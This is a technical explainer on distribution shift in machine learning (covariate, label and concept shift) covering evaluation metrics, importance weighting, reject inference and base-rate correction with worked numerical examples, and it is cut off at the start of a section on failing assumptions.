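# Distribution shift in machine learning: gradual drift, sudden shocks and deployment to new populations

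## What distribution shift is and why it breaks trained models

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama et al., 2009), the first book on the subject, opens with the example of spam filtering. Engineers build a filter from labelled messages, spammers change what they send, and the filter starts to let spam through even though its code is the same. Something similar can happen when a hospital adopts a risk score developed at another hospital, or when a camera company sells its pattern-recognition software for use on other makers' cameras.

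### Learning from examples, and testing on held-out ones

Most of these models come from supervised learning. Developers collect examples, each pairing an input X with a known outcome or label Y, such as the text of an email and whether it was spam. An algorithm then searches a family of functions for the one, f, whose predictions f(X) have the smallest average error on those examples. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or simply "ordinary training".

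A flexible enough function can memorise its training examples, so low error on them is little evidence that it will do well on new ones. Developers therefore keep a random part of the data out of the fitting and count the errors on that part. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

Testing a model on held-out data works for the same reason that opinion polls work. The textbook section *Generalization in Classification* treats the error rate on the test set as a sample average that estimates the error rate in a population. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 held-out cases wrong, the standard error of that 10% is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), a little under one percentage point, and the population rate very probably lies between 8% and 12%. This calculation doesn't depend on how the model works, but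 it does assume that the 1,000 cases are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."), meaning that they are independent random draws from the population on which people will use the model. The estimate doesn't carry over to a different population, just as a poll of one country is no guide to an election in another.

Random splitting can't expose a failure of this assumption, because both parts of the data have the same flaws. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, another textbook section, describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had blood from patients, but healthy men's blood was harder to get, so it asked university students to donate. A classifier would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, even on held-out samples, because students differ from older patients in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the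 disease. Healthy older men, whom a real test would have to clear, were largely missing from the data.

Nickel (2024), in *No free delivery service*, argues that this is close to normal in modern AI. A held-out test is sound when researchers control data collection and can draw test cases from the population they care about. But much current data is whatever people happened to publish online, or their ratings of films that a recommender system had picked for them. Nickel proves that with such data, and without strong assumptions about the world, no estimate of error is reliable for the vast majority of the domain. In the proof, every possible pairing of user and item counts equally, including films that a given user would never look at, so a service that cares mainly about popular films faces an easier problem.

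### The joint distribution and expected error

The joint distribution P(X,Y), the probability of each combination of input and outcome, has to stay the same. In an invented example, a clinic sees 1,000 patients in winter. The input is whether a patient has a fever, and the outcome is whether the patient has flu. Of the 100 patients with flu, 80 have a fever; of the 900 without flu, 45 do. The joint probability of fever and flu is therefore 80 in 1,000, or 0.08.

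There are two ways to split that number into factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

The bar means "given". Starting from the input, 125 of the 1,000 patients have a fever and 80 of those 125 have flu, which gives 0.64 × 0.125 = 0.08. Starting from the outcome, 100 patients have flu and 80 of them have a fever, which gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The factor P(Y|X) is the rule a supervised model is trained to estimate. It is a probability because two patients with identical records can have different illnesses. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) gives hidden causes and noisy labels as common reasons.

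The expected error of a model, also called its risk, is its average loss over the whole joint distribution:

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)], with (X,Y) drawn from P

If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the probability of a mistake. Suppose the clinic's model predicts flu whenever a patient has a fever. Among 1,000 winter patients, it misses 20 cases of flu and raises 45 false alarms, an error of 6.5%, and no other rule using fever alone does better. In summer, only 20 patients in 1,000 have flu. Fever is as common as before among people with flu (16 of 20) and among people without it (49 of 980). The model now makes 4 + 49 = 53 mistakes, an error of 5.3%.

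Despite this apparent improvement, only 16 of the 65 alarms are now correct, about 25% compared with 64% in winter, and a rule that never diagnosed flu would be wrong only 2% of the time. This is the basic way a shift breaks a trained model. The function f stays fixed while P changes, so the f that minimised error under the old P may be a poor choice under the new one.

### What moves, and how it comes to move

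*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift, or distribution shift, as a difference between the joint distribution in training and the joint distribution in use. Many authors call these the "source" and "target" distributions.

This definition is too broad for a developer to use. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of all cats becoming "dogs" overnight and all dogs becoming "cats", while the pictures stay the same. New unlabelled pictures could not reveal the change, however many the developer collected. To make progress, the developer has to assume that some part of the joint distribution stays the same, and each of the three basic kinds of shift corresponds to one such assumption.

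- Covariate shift: the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while the rule P(Y|X) stays the same.
- Label shift: the frequency of outcomes P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same, as at the clinic in summer.
- Concept shift: the rule P(Y|X) changes, so that the same input calls for a different prediction.

These categories overlap, because label shift also changes P(Y|X). At the clinic, the probability of flu given a fever fell from 0.64 to 0.25. The term "concept shift" is therefore most useful for changes in P(Y|X) that new outcome frequencies can't explain. Several parts of the distribution can also change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such mixtures were rarer than the pure kinds, though they gave no count, and considered them "impossible to solve" at the time.

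"Drift", "shock" and "new population" describe how a shift came about. Drift can mean any change over time, but here it means slow change. A shock is a sudden change with an outside cause, such as a pandemic, and it may or may not reverse. A new population means that the model is being used on different people or in a different place, though the world itself may not have changed. Any of these can change any part of the distribution.

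| | Covariate shift: P(X) moves | Label shift: P(Y) moves | Concept shift: P(Y\|X) moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drift** | A traffic camera's lens wears, and its pictures of the same vehicles grow blurrier | A disease slowly becomes more common, with unchanged symptoms | Clothes that counted as fashionable no longer do |
| **Shock** | A public smoking ban changes people's habits, while a given habit carries the same cancer risk | A flu outbreak multiplies cases within weeks, with the usual symptoms | Doctors adopt new criteria for a mental illness, and the same patient now gets another diagnosis |
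| **New population** | A heart-risk model moves from general practice to a specialist hospital, where patients have more risk factors | A chest-pain model moves to a cardiac centre, where more of the patients are having heart attacks | A search engine built for the US opens in the UK, where "football" means another sport |

Each cell assumes that something did not change, and that assumption can be wrong. The smoking ban example comes from Amos Storkey's opening chapter of the 2009 volume, where he notes in a footnote that he is ignoring passive smoking. A ban that reduces passive smoking would also lower the risk for people whose own habits stay the same. The rule would then change too, and the example would also belong in the right-hand column.

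### Where the vocabulary came from

The 2009 book grew out of a workshop at the 2006 NIPS conference, a leading machine-learning meeting. Its editors observed that textbook methods assume identical training and test distributions, and they set out to study what follows without that assumption. "Covariate shift" was already in circulation; Storkey credits it to a paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira from 2000. His own chapter lists six forms of dataset shift:

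- covariate shift
- prior probability shift, the older name for label shift
- sample selection bias
- imbalanced data
- domain shift, meaning a change in measurement
- source component shift, a change in the strength of the components that contribute to the data

The list mixes what changes with why it changes, and concept shift isn't on it.

Three years later, Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardize the terminology. They found that researchers used many names for the same idea, among them "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points", and sometimes used the same name for incompatible ideas. One paper had even defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), which others required to stay fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues separated types of shift from causes such as biased sampling or a changing environment, as the grid above does. They also limited covariate shift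 to cases where the inputs cause the outcome, and prior probability shift to cases where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Later definitions, such as those in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), keep the formulas but drop the causal condition.

The confusion persisted, and the 2012 paper contributed to it. Its formal definition of prior probability shift holds P(X|Y) fixed, but the summary at its end holds P(Y|X) fixed. If P(Y|X) is fixed and an outcome becomes more common, the distribution of inputs must have changed, which is covariate shift. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) contains the same error. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes label shift as a change in the labels while the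 input distribution stays the same. That requires P(Y|X) to change, which is concept shift.

The use of "concept drift" is even less consistent. *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (2024) applies the term to any change in the joint distribution. *CaDrift* (2026) divides it into "virtual" drift, where only the input distribution changes, and "real" drift, where the rule relating inputs to outputs changes, and gives "distributional shift" as another name for real drift only. Readers should therefore check a paper's formula to see which kind of change it means.

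### Accuracy, AUROC, AUPR and calibration

How much damage a shift appears to do depends on how performance is measured. Suppose a model predicts ten patients' risk of an illness. Two are ill, with predicted risks of 0.60 and 0.50. Of the eight healthy patients, one has a predicted risk of 0.55 and the other seven have 0.05. Doctors count a predicted risk of 0.50 or more as a positive result.

Accuracy is the share of correct classifications, here nine out of ten. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank people. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains it as the probability that a random person with the condition gets a higher score than a random person without it. Here 15 of the 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is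 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, also measures ranking but uses only the alarms and the true cases. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of ill patients who set off an alarm. A common approximation of AUPR is the average of the precision values at each ill patient going down the ranking, which here are 1/1 and 2/3 and average 0.83. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies. The simplest check compares the sum of the predicted risks, here 2.0 expected cases, with the two cases that occurred.

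Now a screening programme adopts the model. Its population has ten times as many healthy people per ill person as the original population, but the distribution of scores within each group is the same, so this is pure label shift.

| | Clinic: 2 ill of 10 | Screening: 2 ill of 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Accuracy of calling everyone healthy | 80% | 98% |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| AUPR (average precision) | 0.83 | 0.58 |
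| Expected cases against actual cases | 2.0 against 2 | 10.1 against 2 |

Accuracy hardly changes, although the model has gone from useful to worse than no model by that measure. AUROC doesn't change, AUPR falls by a third, and the predicted risks are now about five times too high overall.

Researchers disagree about which ranking score to trust when cases are rare. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports both AUROC and AUPR because a high AUROC can hide low precision among the top-ranked patients. Van Calster and colleagues deny that AUROC is misleading. They object to AUPR because it ignores healthy people whom the model correctly does not flag, and because it depends on how common the condition is. That dependence complicates comparisons across a shift, since AUPR can drop at a new hospital merely because the illness is rarer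 there. AUPR therefore needs to be reported with the outcome frequency. Neither score detects bad calibration. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave both unchanged, even if no patient then reached the threshold for treatment.

AUROC and calibration also respond to different kinds of shift, as *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) explains. AUROC depends on how inputs are distributed within each outcome group, P(X|Y), so label shift doesn't change it. Calibration depends on P(Y|X), so a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated under covariate shift, though its AUROC may rise or fall with the mix of patients. In 1,170 published re-tests of cardiovascular models, AUROC varied more for models that forecast future illness than for models that diagnose a present one, as van Amsterdam expected, but only 16 of the re-tests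 concerned diagnostic models, so the evidence on those is thin. For a forecasting model in a new clinic, a changed AUROC alone is therefore weak evidence that P(Y|X) has changed, and a marked loss of calibration is a better reason to investigate.

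## Covariate shift: the inputs change but the rule does not

Statisticians call an input to a model, such as a patient's age, a covariate. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) wrote q₀(x) for the density of the covariates in the observed data, meaning how concentrated cases are around the value x, and q₁(x) for their density in the population the model needs to predict well. Under covariate shift, these densities differ but the rule P(Y|X) stays the same.

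Because the rule stays the same, the best possible prediction for any given input does too. Moreno-Torres and colleagues get this wrong in one of their illustrations. They centre two classes on −1.5 and 1.5 in the training data, move the second to 0.5 in the test data, and show the best dividing line moving with it. This is concept shift, because an input of −0.25 more probably belongs to the first class in the training data but to the second in the test data.

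### How a change in inputs does harm

A model too simple to express the true rule has to be wrong somewhere, and ordinary training puts the larger errors where training data are sparse. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a straight line to the curve sin(x)/x, which falls more steeply around x = 2 than around x = 1. Their training inputs cluster around 1 and their deployment inputs around 2. Even with unlimited training data, the ordinary line would predict about 0.53 at x = 2, where the true value is 0.45. A line fitted to inputs around 2 would be almost exact there. It would have a larger error than the ordinary line at x = 0.5, but that hardly matters if such inputs no longer occur.

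A flexible model, such as a large neural network, doesn't have to make that trade, but it lacks evidence where training inputs are sparse. Many different functions fit the few examples there equally well, and the held-out test contains too few similar cases to distinguish the good functions from the bad. If 1% of the patients in a dataset are over 80, a held-out test of 1,000 has about ten of them. Getting half of those ten wrong adds only half a percentage point to the model's overall error, so a developer may not notice the problem until the model is used in a clinic for the elderly.

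### When it does no lasting harm

Statisticians call a model correctly specified if some setting of its parameters, θ*, reproduces the true rule exactly. In that case covariate shift does no lasting harm, and the proof is short. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, takes the negative log-likelihood as the loss, so that a model pays −log p(y|x) when it gave the actual outcome y the probability p(y|x). At any input x, the expected loss of another setting θ exceeds that of θ* by

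E[−log p_θ(Y|x)] − E[−log p_θ\*(Y|x)] = KL(p_θ\*(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x)) ≥ 0

The term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. Since θ* is best at every x, it is also best on average over any distribution of x, including the training and deployment distributions. For linear regression, Tian shows that the deployment error is the unavoidable noise plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

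The shift still matters while n is small. If the estimated slope is off by 0.1, the prediction is off by 0.1 at one unit from the centre of the training data and by 1 at ten units. Correct specification is also a demanding condition, since the model has to match the true rule at every input that will come up in use, including those that were rare in training.

### Importance weighting

For a model that is not correctly specified, there is a standard correction. The idea is to count each training example more heavily if its input is more common in deployment than in training, and less heavily if it is rarer. The derivation, which Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give for continuous inputs, takes three lines when the inputs are discrete:

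R_dep(f) = Σₓ P_dep(x) · E[loss | x]

= Σₓ P_train(x) · (P_dep(x) / P_train(x)) · E[loss | x]

= E_train[w(X) · loss(f(X), Y)], where w(x) = P_dep(x) / P_train(x)

The left-hand side is the expected error in deployment, which the developer wants to know but can't measure directly without deployment labels. The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, for which the developer has labels. The second line multiplies and divides by P_train(x), so P_train(x) must be above zero wherever P_dep(x) is. The third line replaces deployment outcomes with training outcomes, which is valid only if the rule hasn't changed. To compute the weights, the developer needs a sample of deployment inputs but not their labels.

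Shimodaira proved that this ratio is the best possible weight when the model is misspecified and the sample is large. When the model is correctly specified, it is best to weight all examples equally, because each is evidence about the same θ* and giving some of them less weight wastes information.

As a worked example, suppose a diagnostic model serves two age groups whose proportions change.

| | Under 60 | 60 and over |
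|---|---|---|
| Share of training data | 80% | 20% |
| Share in deployment | 30% | 70% |
| Error rate within the group | 5% | 20% |
| Weight | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 | 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 |

On held-out data from the training distribution, the average error is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. In deployment it is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%, although the model is no worse at any given age. Applying the weights gives the deployment figure using only the held-out data: 0.8 × 0.375 × 5% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 20% = 15.5%. Whether the model is fair to the older group is a separate question, which belongs with changed group proportions.

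Used this way, the weights correct the estimate but don't change the model. Retraining with the same weights lowers the error only if the model has to trade accuracy in one group against accuracy in the other. If it can fit each group separately, multiplying all of a group's losses by a constant doesn't change the best fit for that group.

### What the weights cost

Weighted data are worth less than the same number of examples drawn directly from deployment, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate the average. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

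n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With 800 younger patients and 200 older ones, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 2,562.5, so n_eff is 1,000,000 / 2,562.5, or about 390. This formula is an approximation that leaves out the losses. Here the heavily weighted group has more variable losses, so the weighted estimate of 15.5% is less precise than an n_eff of 390 implies. Its standard error is about two percentage points, roughly what 325 patients drawn directly from deployment would give.

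Maia Polo and Vicente connect the effective share of the data to learning as well as to estimation. They adapt a known bound on the gap between a model's weighted training error and its true deployment error, and show that the bound is proportional to one over the square root of the effective share. With a share of 0.39, the bound is 1.6 times as large as with no shift.

A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power λ between 0 (ordinary training) and 1 (full weighting). With λ = 0.5, the weights in the example become 0.61 and 1.87, and the effective sample size rises to about 750. This reduces noise but introduces some bias, because older patients make up only 43% of the total weight, compared with 70% of patients in deployment.

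Full weighting can easily do worse than no weighting. Zhang and colleagues predicted the birth weight of American babies born in 2024 with linear models fitted to between 50 and 200 birth records from 2016. At all four sample sizes, full weighting predicted worse than no weighting. An average over several strengths of weighting did best. The differences were small. With 50 records, the average squared error was about 0.003 squared kilograms higher with full weighting than with none. In their simulations with a misspecified model, no weighting did well when data were few and noisy, and stronger weighting did relatively better as the noise fell. This fits Shimodaira's theory, because the bias that weighting removes matters more when there is less noise.

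### Overlap

The derivation first assumes overlap, which means that every kind of input that occurs in deployment also occurs in training. If the training data contain nobody over 60, the older group's weight is 0.7 / 0, which is undefined, and there are no examples to weight. The developer can then only extrapolate, and must use knowledge of the subject to justify doing so.

Near-failures of overlap are more common than complete failures and less obvious. If older patients were 5% of the training data instead of 20%, 1,000 examples would be worth about 100, and at 1% they would be worth about 20. With continuous inputs, the ratio can grow without limit even though the two distributions overlap everywhere. If the inputs are normally distributed in both training and deployment, and their variance in deployment is at least double that in training, the average squared weight is infinite, so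 the effective share of the data falls towards zero as the sample grows.

### Estimating the ratio in many dimensions

A developer can compute the weights by counting when there are two age groups, but this is impossible with hundreds of inputs. Researchers then prefer to estimate the ratio of the two densities directly, rather than estimate each density and divide one by the other. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* explains that dividing separate estimates tends to perform poorly because estimating a density is itself a hard problem.

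One way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to tell deployment inputs from training inputs. Given 1,000 of each in the age example, the older group contains 700 deployment cases and 200 training cases. A good classifier gives an older patient a 700/900 probability of coming from deployment. The odds are 700 to 200, or 3.5, which is the weight for that group. The same kind of classifier can also detect that inputs have changed. If the two distributions are very far apart, the classifier separates them almost perfectly and its odds become unreliable. For such cases, *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) points to "telescoping", which builds up the ratio between the two distributions through a chain of intermediate ones.

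Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding inputs can never raise the effective sample size in the population, even if the ratio is known exactly. Suppose that five independent yes-or-no inputs each shift from 80/20 to 30/70. Each shift alone would reduce the effective sample size to about 39% of the actual number of examples. Together they reduce it to 0.39⁵, or about 0.9%, so 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about nine. The weights vary with all five inputs, even if four of them have nothing to do with the outcome.

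Both problems are reasons to weight on fewer inputs. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) first train a network to compress the inputs into a few features that predict the label, then estimate the ratio for only those features. In their theory, for functions with bounded slope and ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound on the excess error takes about 4,000 times as much data with ten inputs, but only 16 times as much with two features. In experiments on six datasets, their method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared.

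The gain depends on the compression keeping all the information that matters for the prediction. Suppose it drops age, and older people have a 40% risk of an illness that affects 10% of younger people. If older people make up 20% of the patients who look identical without age in training, but 70% in deployment, the average risk for these patients rises from 16% to 31%. The compression has turned covariate shift into concept shift, and weights on the remaining features can't correct for this. Jiao and colleagues include a term for this mismatch in their error bound.

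### An unchanged rule

The same thing happens when nobody ever recorded age, so whether a shift counts as covariate shift depends on which inputs the developer has. Two hospitals may treat the same disease the same way and still differ in P(Y|X), because X leaves out smoking, income or the reason for referral.

This assumption is harder to check than overlap because it can't be tested with unlabelled inputs. In the age example, suppose the older patients at the new site are frailer in ways that the data don't show, and the model is wrong about 30% of them instead of 20%. The true error is then 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5%, but the weighted estimate is still 15.5%, with the same standard error as before. Only labels from the new site would reveal the difference, though even a modest number would help. Among 100 labelled older patients, the developer would find about 30 errors on average, compared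 with 20 at the old rate.

### Why weights fade in large neural networks

Importance weighting was developed when models were small. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) asked whether it works in networks large enough to fit every training example. They trained a network to tell 5,000 pictures of cats from 5,000 of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had almost disappeared. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a picture the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is somewhat inflated because it compares majority votes over nine runs. The experiment weighted classes, as in corrections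 for label shift, but the explanation for the fading effect also applies to weights on inputs.

Weighting the training examples influences which ones a model gets wrong when it cannot fit them all. The weights matter much less when a network can classify every training example correctly and is trained for long enough. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is close to e^(−m) for an example on the right side of the boundary by a large margin m. A weight w changes this to w · e^(−m), which equals e^(−(m − ln w)), so even a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. As training continues, the network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its outputs, which increases the margins until 5.5 is negligible by comparison.

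Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, training a linear model leads to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, whatever the importance weights. The weights affect only how quickly training gets there. If no straight boundary separates the classes, the weights do change the final model.

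Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed the failure of importance weighting to the exponential shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. They replaced it with a loss that falls off like 1/m, where m is the margin, so a weight of 256 still matters when m is large. On images of cats and dogs and images of faces, the weighted version of this loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to nine percentage points. Oddly, weights more extreme than the true ratio worked better still.

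The shape of the loss can't be the whole explanation, though. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, found the same fading with squared error, which has no exponential tail. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, training can move the parameters only in directions set by the training inputs. Only one setting they can reach fits all the examples, so weighted and unweighted training both end there. They extended the result to very wide networks and showed that regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

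These results agree more than their titles suggest. Weights have a lasting effect when something prevents a perfect fit or when the loss is specially designed for them. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored some of the effect, and that removing examples from one class worked where down-weighting them did not. Stopping training early also preserves the effect, and developers often do this anyway. BERT, a language model that Byrd and Lipton adapted to detect paraphrases, is usually fine-tuned for three or four passes through the data, but the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Weights used to estimate error on held-out data do not have this problem, because the effect fades only during training.

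### Rejected loan applicants

Covariate shift often arises because someone chose which cases would get a label. A bank that wants to predict defaults has repayment records only for the people it lent to, but it will use the model on everyone who applies. Statisticians call this sample selection bias, and attempts to correct for it in credit scoring are called "reject inference". Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe the selection with a variable s, which is 1 if the bank approved the loan and 0 if it didn't. The bank's options for correcting the bias depend on what determined s.

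If the bank decided only from facts on the application form, and those facts are also the model's inputs, then P(s=1|x,y) = P(s=1|x), and the result is covariate shift. The right weight for each approved applicant is proportional to 1/P(s=1|x). Suppose the bank approved 90% of applicants with a steady income and 10% of those without. Each approved applicant without a steady income then represents ten such applicants and gets a weight of 10, while each approved applicant with a steady income gets a weight of 1.11. Banks keep the forms of people they reject, so they can estimate these approval rates.

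Now suppose loan officers also met the applicants and, among those without a steady income, approved the 10% who seemed most reliable. Perhaps 5% of those approved defaulted, whereas 30% of the whole group would have. Counting each approved applicant ten times to represent the whole group still gives a default rate of 5%. Selection now depends on the outcome even among people with identical forms, so the rule linking forms to defaults differs between approved applicants and all applicants.

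The best-known remedy comes from the economist James Heckman. It first models who gets approved, then adds a term from that model to the model that predicts default, to account for unrecorded factors that affect both. It assumes that both models are linear with normally distributed errors. Moreno-Torres and colleagues add that it often needs a good predictor of approval that doesn't predict default, such as, perhaps, how strict the loan officer was.

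A strict cut-off causes a different problem. If the bank rejects everyone with a credit score below 600, P(s=1|x) is zero for those people, so their weight would be 1/0 and overlap fails. Moreno-Torres and colleagues suggest treating this case like selection on unrecorded factors, but the result then depends on an assumed model that the bank can't check, because it has no repayment records for scores below 600. The bank could collect some by approving a small random share of those applicants, though this would lead to more defaults.

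## Label shift: the outcomes become more or less common

When a disease becomes more common, its symptoms usually stay the same. This is label shift, in which P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia model trained on chest X-rays from a period when 0.1% of patients had the disease. For several months the model flags about 0.1% of patients, and then in January it flags 5%.

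The new rate of pneumonia is probably higher than that 5%. Suppose the model catches 70% of cases. In the early months, it correctly flagged 0.07% of all patients and falsely flagged another 0.03%. False alarms are still rare in January, so nearly all of the flagged 5% have pneumonia. Because they make up only 70% of cases, about 7% of patients have the disease. The model's risk predictions for individual patients are also too low, because it was trained when the disease was rare.

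Researchers can create label shift themselves. In a case-control study, they might recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people, so a model fitted to the data learns a prevalence of 50%, whatever the rate is in the population.

### Correcting a probability for a new base rate

The base rate is the frequency of an outcome before anyone looks at the inputs, such as the prevalence of a disease. If the new base rate is known, correcting the model's predictions takes one line of arithmetic. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the formula by writing Bayes' rule twice, once for training and once for deployment:

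P_train(x|y) = P_train(y|x) · P_train(x) / P_train(y)

P_dep(x|y) = P_dep(y|x) · P_dep(x) / P_dep(y)

Under label shift the two left-hand sides are equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving for the new prediction gives

P_dep(y|x) = [P_train(x) / P_dep(x)] · [P_dep(y) / P_train(y)] · P_train(y|x)

The factor in the first bracket is the same for every outcome, so it does not need to be calculated. It is enough to multiply each outcome's predicted probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

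Suppose a model trained on data with 10% prevalence estimates a patient's risk of illness at 50%, but prevalence is now 40%. The weight for "ill" is 0.5 × 0.4/0.1 = 2, and the weight for "healthy" is 0.5 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.33. Dividing the "ill" weight by the total gives a corrected risk of 2/2.33, or about 86%.

With two outcomes, this multiplies every patient's odds of illness by the same number, here 6. A predicted risk of 10% becomes 40%, and doctors who treat anyone with a risk above 50% should now treat anyone the original model scored above 14%. The correction doesn't change how the model ranks patients, so its AUROC stays the same.

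Developers can instead retrain the model, using the ratios of base rates as importance weights, but the effect of these weights can fade in large networks. Correcting the outputs avoids that problem but requires the original probabilities to be accurate. For example, if only 30% of the patients with a score of 50% were ill in the training population, the corrected score after the shift would be 86%, when the true probability is 72%.

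In medical imaging, developers often skip this step. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) covers 30 medical classification tasks and shows experimentally that ignoring a change in prevalence can badly distort predicted risks, decision thresholds and performance estimates.

### Estimating the base rate from a count of predictions

A clinic often doesn't know the new prevalence, because nobody has confirmed the diagnoses yet. It can still count how many patients the model flags. Suppose that on held-out training data the model had a sensitivity of 90% (it flagged 90% of ill patients) and a specificity of 95% (it flagged only 5% of healthy ones). If the new prevalence is π, then

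share flagged = 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π)

If the model now flags 39% of patients, the estimated prevalence is π = (0.39 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.40. The share of patients flagged is close to the prevalence here only by chance. At a prevalence of 1%, the same model would flag 5.9% of patients.

Lipton and colleagues use the general version of this calculation. With k possible outcomes, a confusion matrix records how often the model predicts each outcome for each true outcome. This gives k equations for the k unknown base rates. The calculation is valid because a prediction depends only on the inputs, so if ill patients have the same symptoms as before, the model flags the same share of them.

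The model doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, as long as its errors are known. The number of inputs doesn't matter either, although it does when correcting for covariate shift, because an X-ray with a million pixels enters the equations as a single prediction. In experiments on handwritten digits, Lipton and colleagues found that their estimates improved faster with more data than those of a method that compared the images. That method also became too slow beyond about 8,000 examples. Epidemiologists had published a version of the basic calculation in 1966, which Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper.

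The estimate is much less precise when the model is poor at separating ill patients from healthy ones. With 1,000 new patients in the example above, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is about 1.8 percentage points, even if sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. If the model instead flagged 55% of ill patients and 45% of healthy ones, the denominator would fall from 0.85 to 0.10 and the standard error would rise to about 16 points.

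### Estimating it by repeated correction

Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses the predicted probabilities themselves instead of yes-or-no predictions. It is an instance of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting models when some of the data, here the labels, are missing. It starts from the training base rate and repeats two steps:

1. Correct every new patient's predicted risk for the current estimate of the base rate.
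2. Average the corrected risks, and take the average as the next estimate.

In the example, 10% of the training patients were ill, including 66.7% of those flagged and 1.2% of the rest. Applying these risks to the new patients, 39% of whom are flagged, gives an average risk of 0.39 × 66.7% + 0.61 × 1.2% = 26.7%. Correcting the risks for a prevalence of 26.7% and averaging again gives 36.1%. Further rounds give 38.9% and 39.7%, and the estimates settle at 40%. Each round makes the new inputs more probable under the model, until no change in the base rate can make them more so.

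Both methods give 40% here because the model has only two possible scores. With more possible scores, they can differ. Saerens and colleagues compared them on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on 50 cases from each of two classes, then tested them on data in which one class made up 20% of cases.

| | Diabetes | Breast cancer | Liver disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated base rate, EM (true value 20%) | 24.8% | 18.0% | 24.6% |
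| Estimated base rate, confusion matrix | 31.3% | 26.2% | 21.5% |
| Accuracy without correction | 67.4% | 91.3% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy after EM | 76.3% | 92.0% | 75.7% |
| Accuracy after confusion matrix | 74.4% | 92.1% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy with the true base rate | 78.3% | 92.6% | 79.1% |

Even rough estimates of the base rate recovered most of the available accuracy on the diabetes and liver disorders datasets. EM estimated the base rate better on two of the three datasets, but the comparison probably put the confusion matrix method at a disadvantage, because Saerens and colleagues calculated the matrix on the training data. Models make fewer errors on examples they were trained on, so the assumed error rates were probably too low. Lipton and colleagues use held-out data, which avoids this bias.

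Correcting for a change in the base rate when there was none lowered accuracy only slightly, from 87.0% to 86.9% on an artificial dataset. Saerens and colleagues still recommend first testing whether the new base rate fits the inputs significantly better than the old one.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) describes these as still the two main approaches and proposes a method that gave better estimates than EM on two standard image datasets.

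### When the conditions fail

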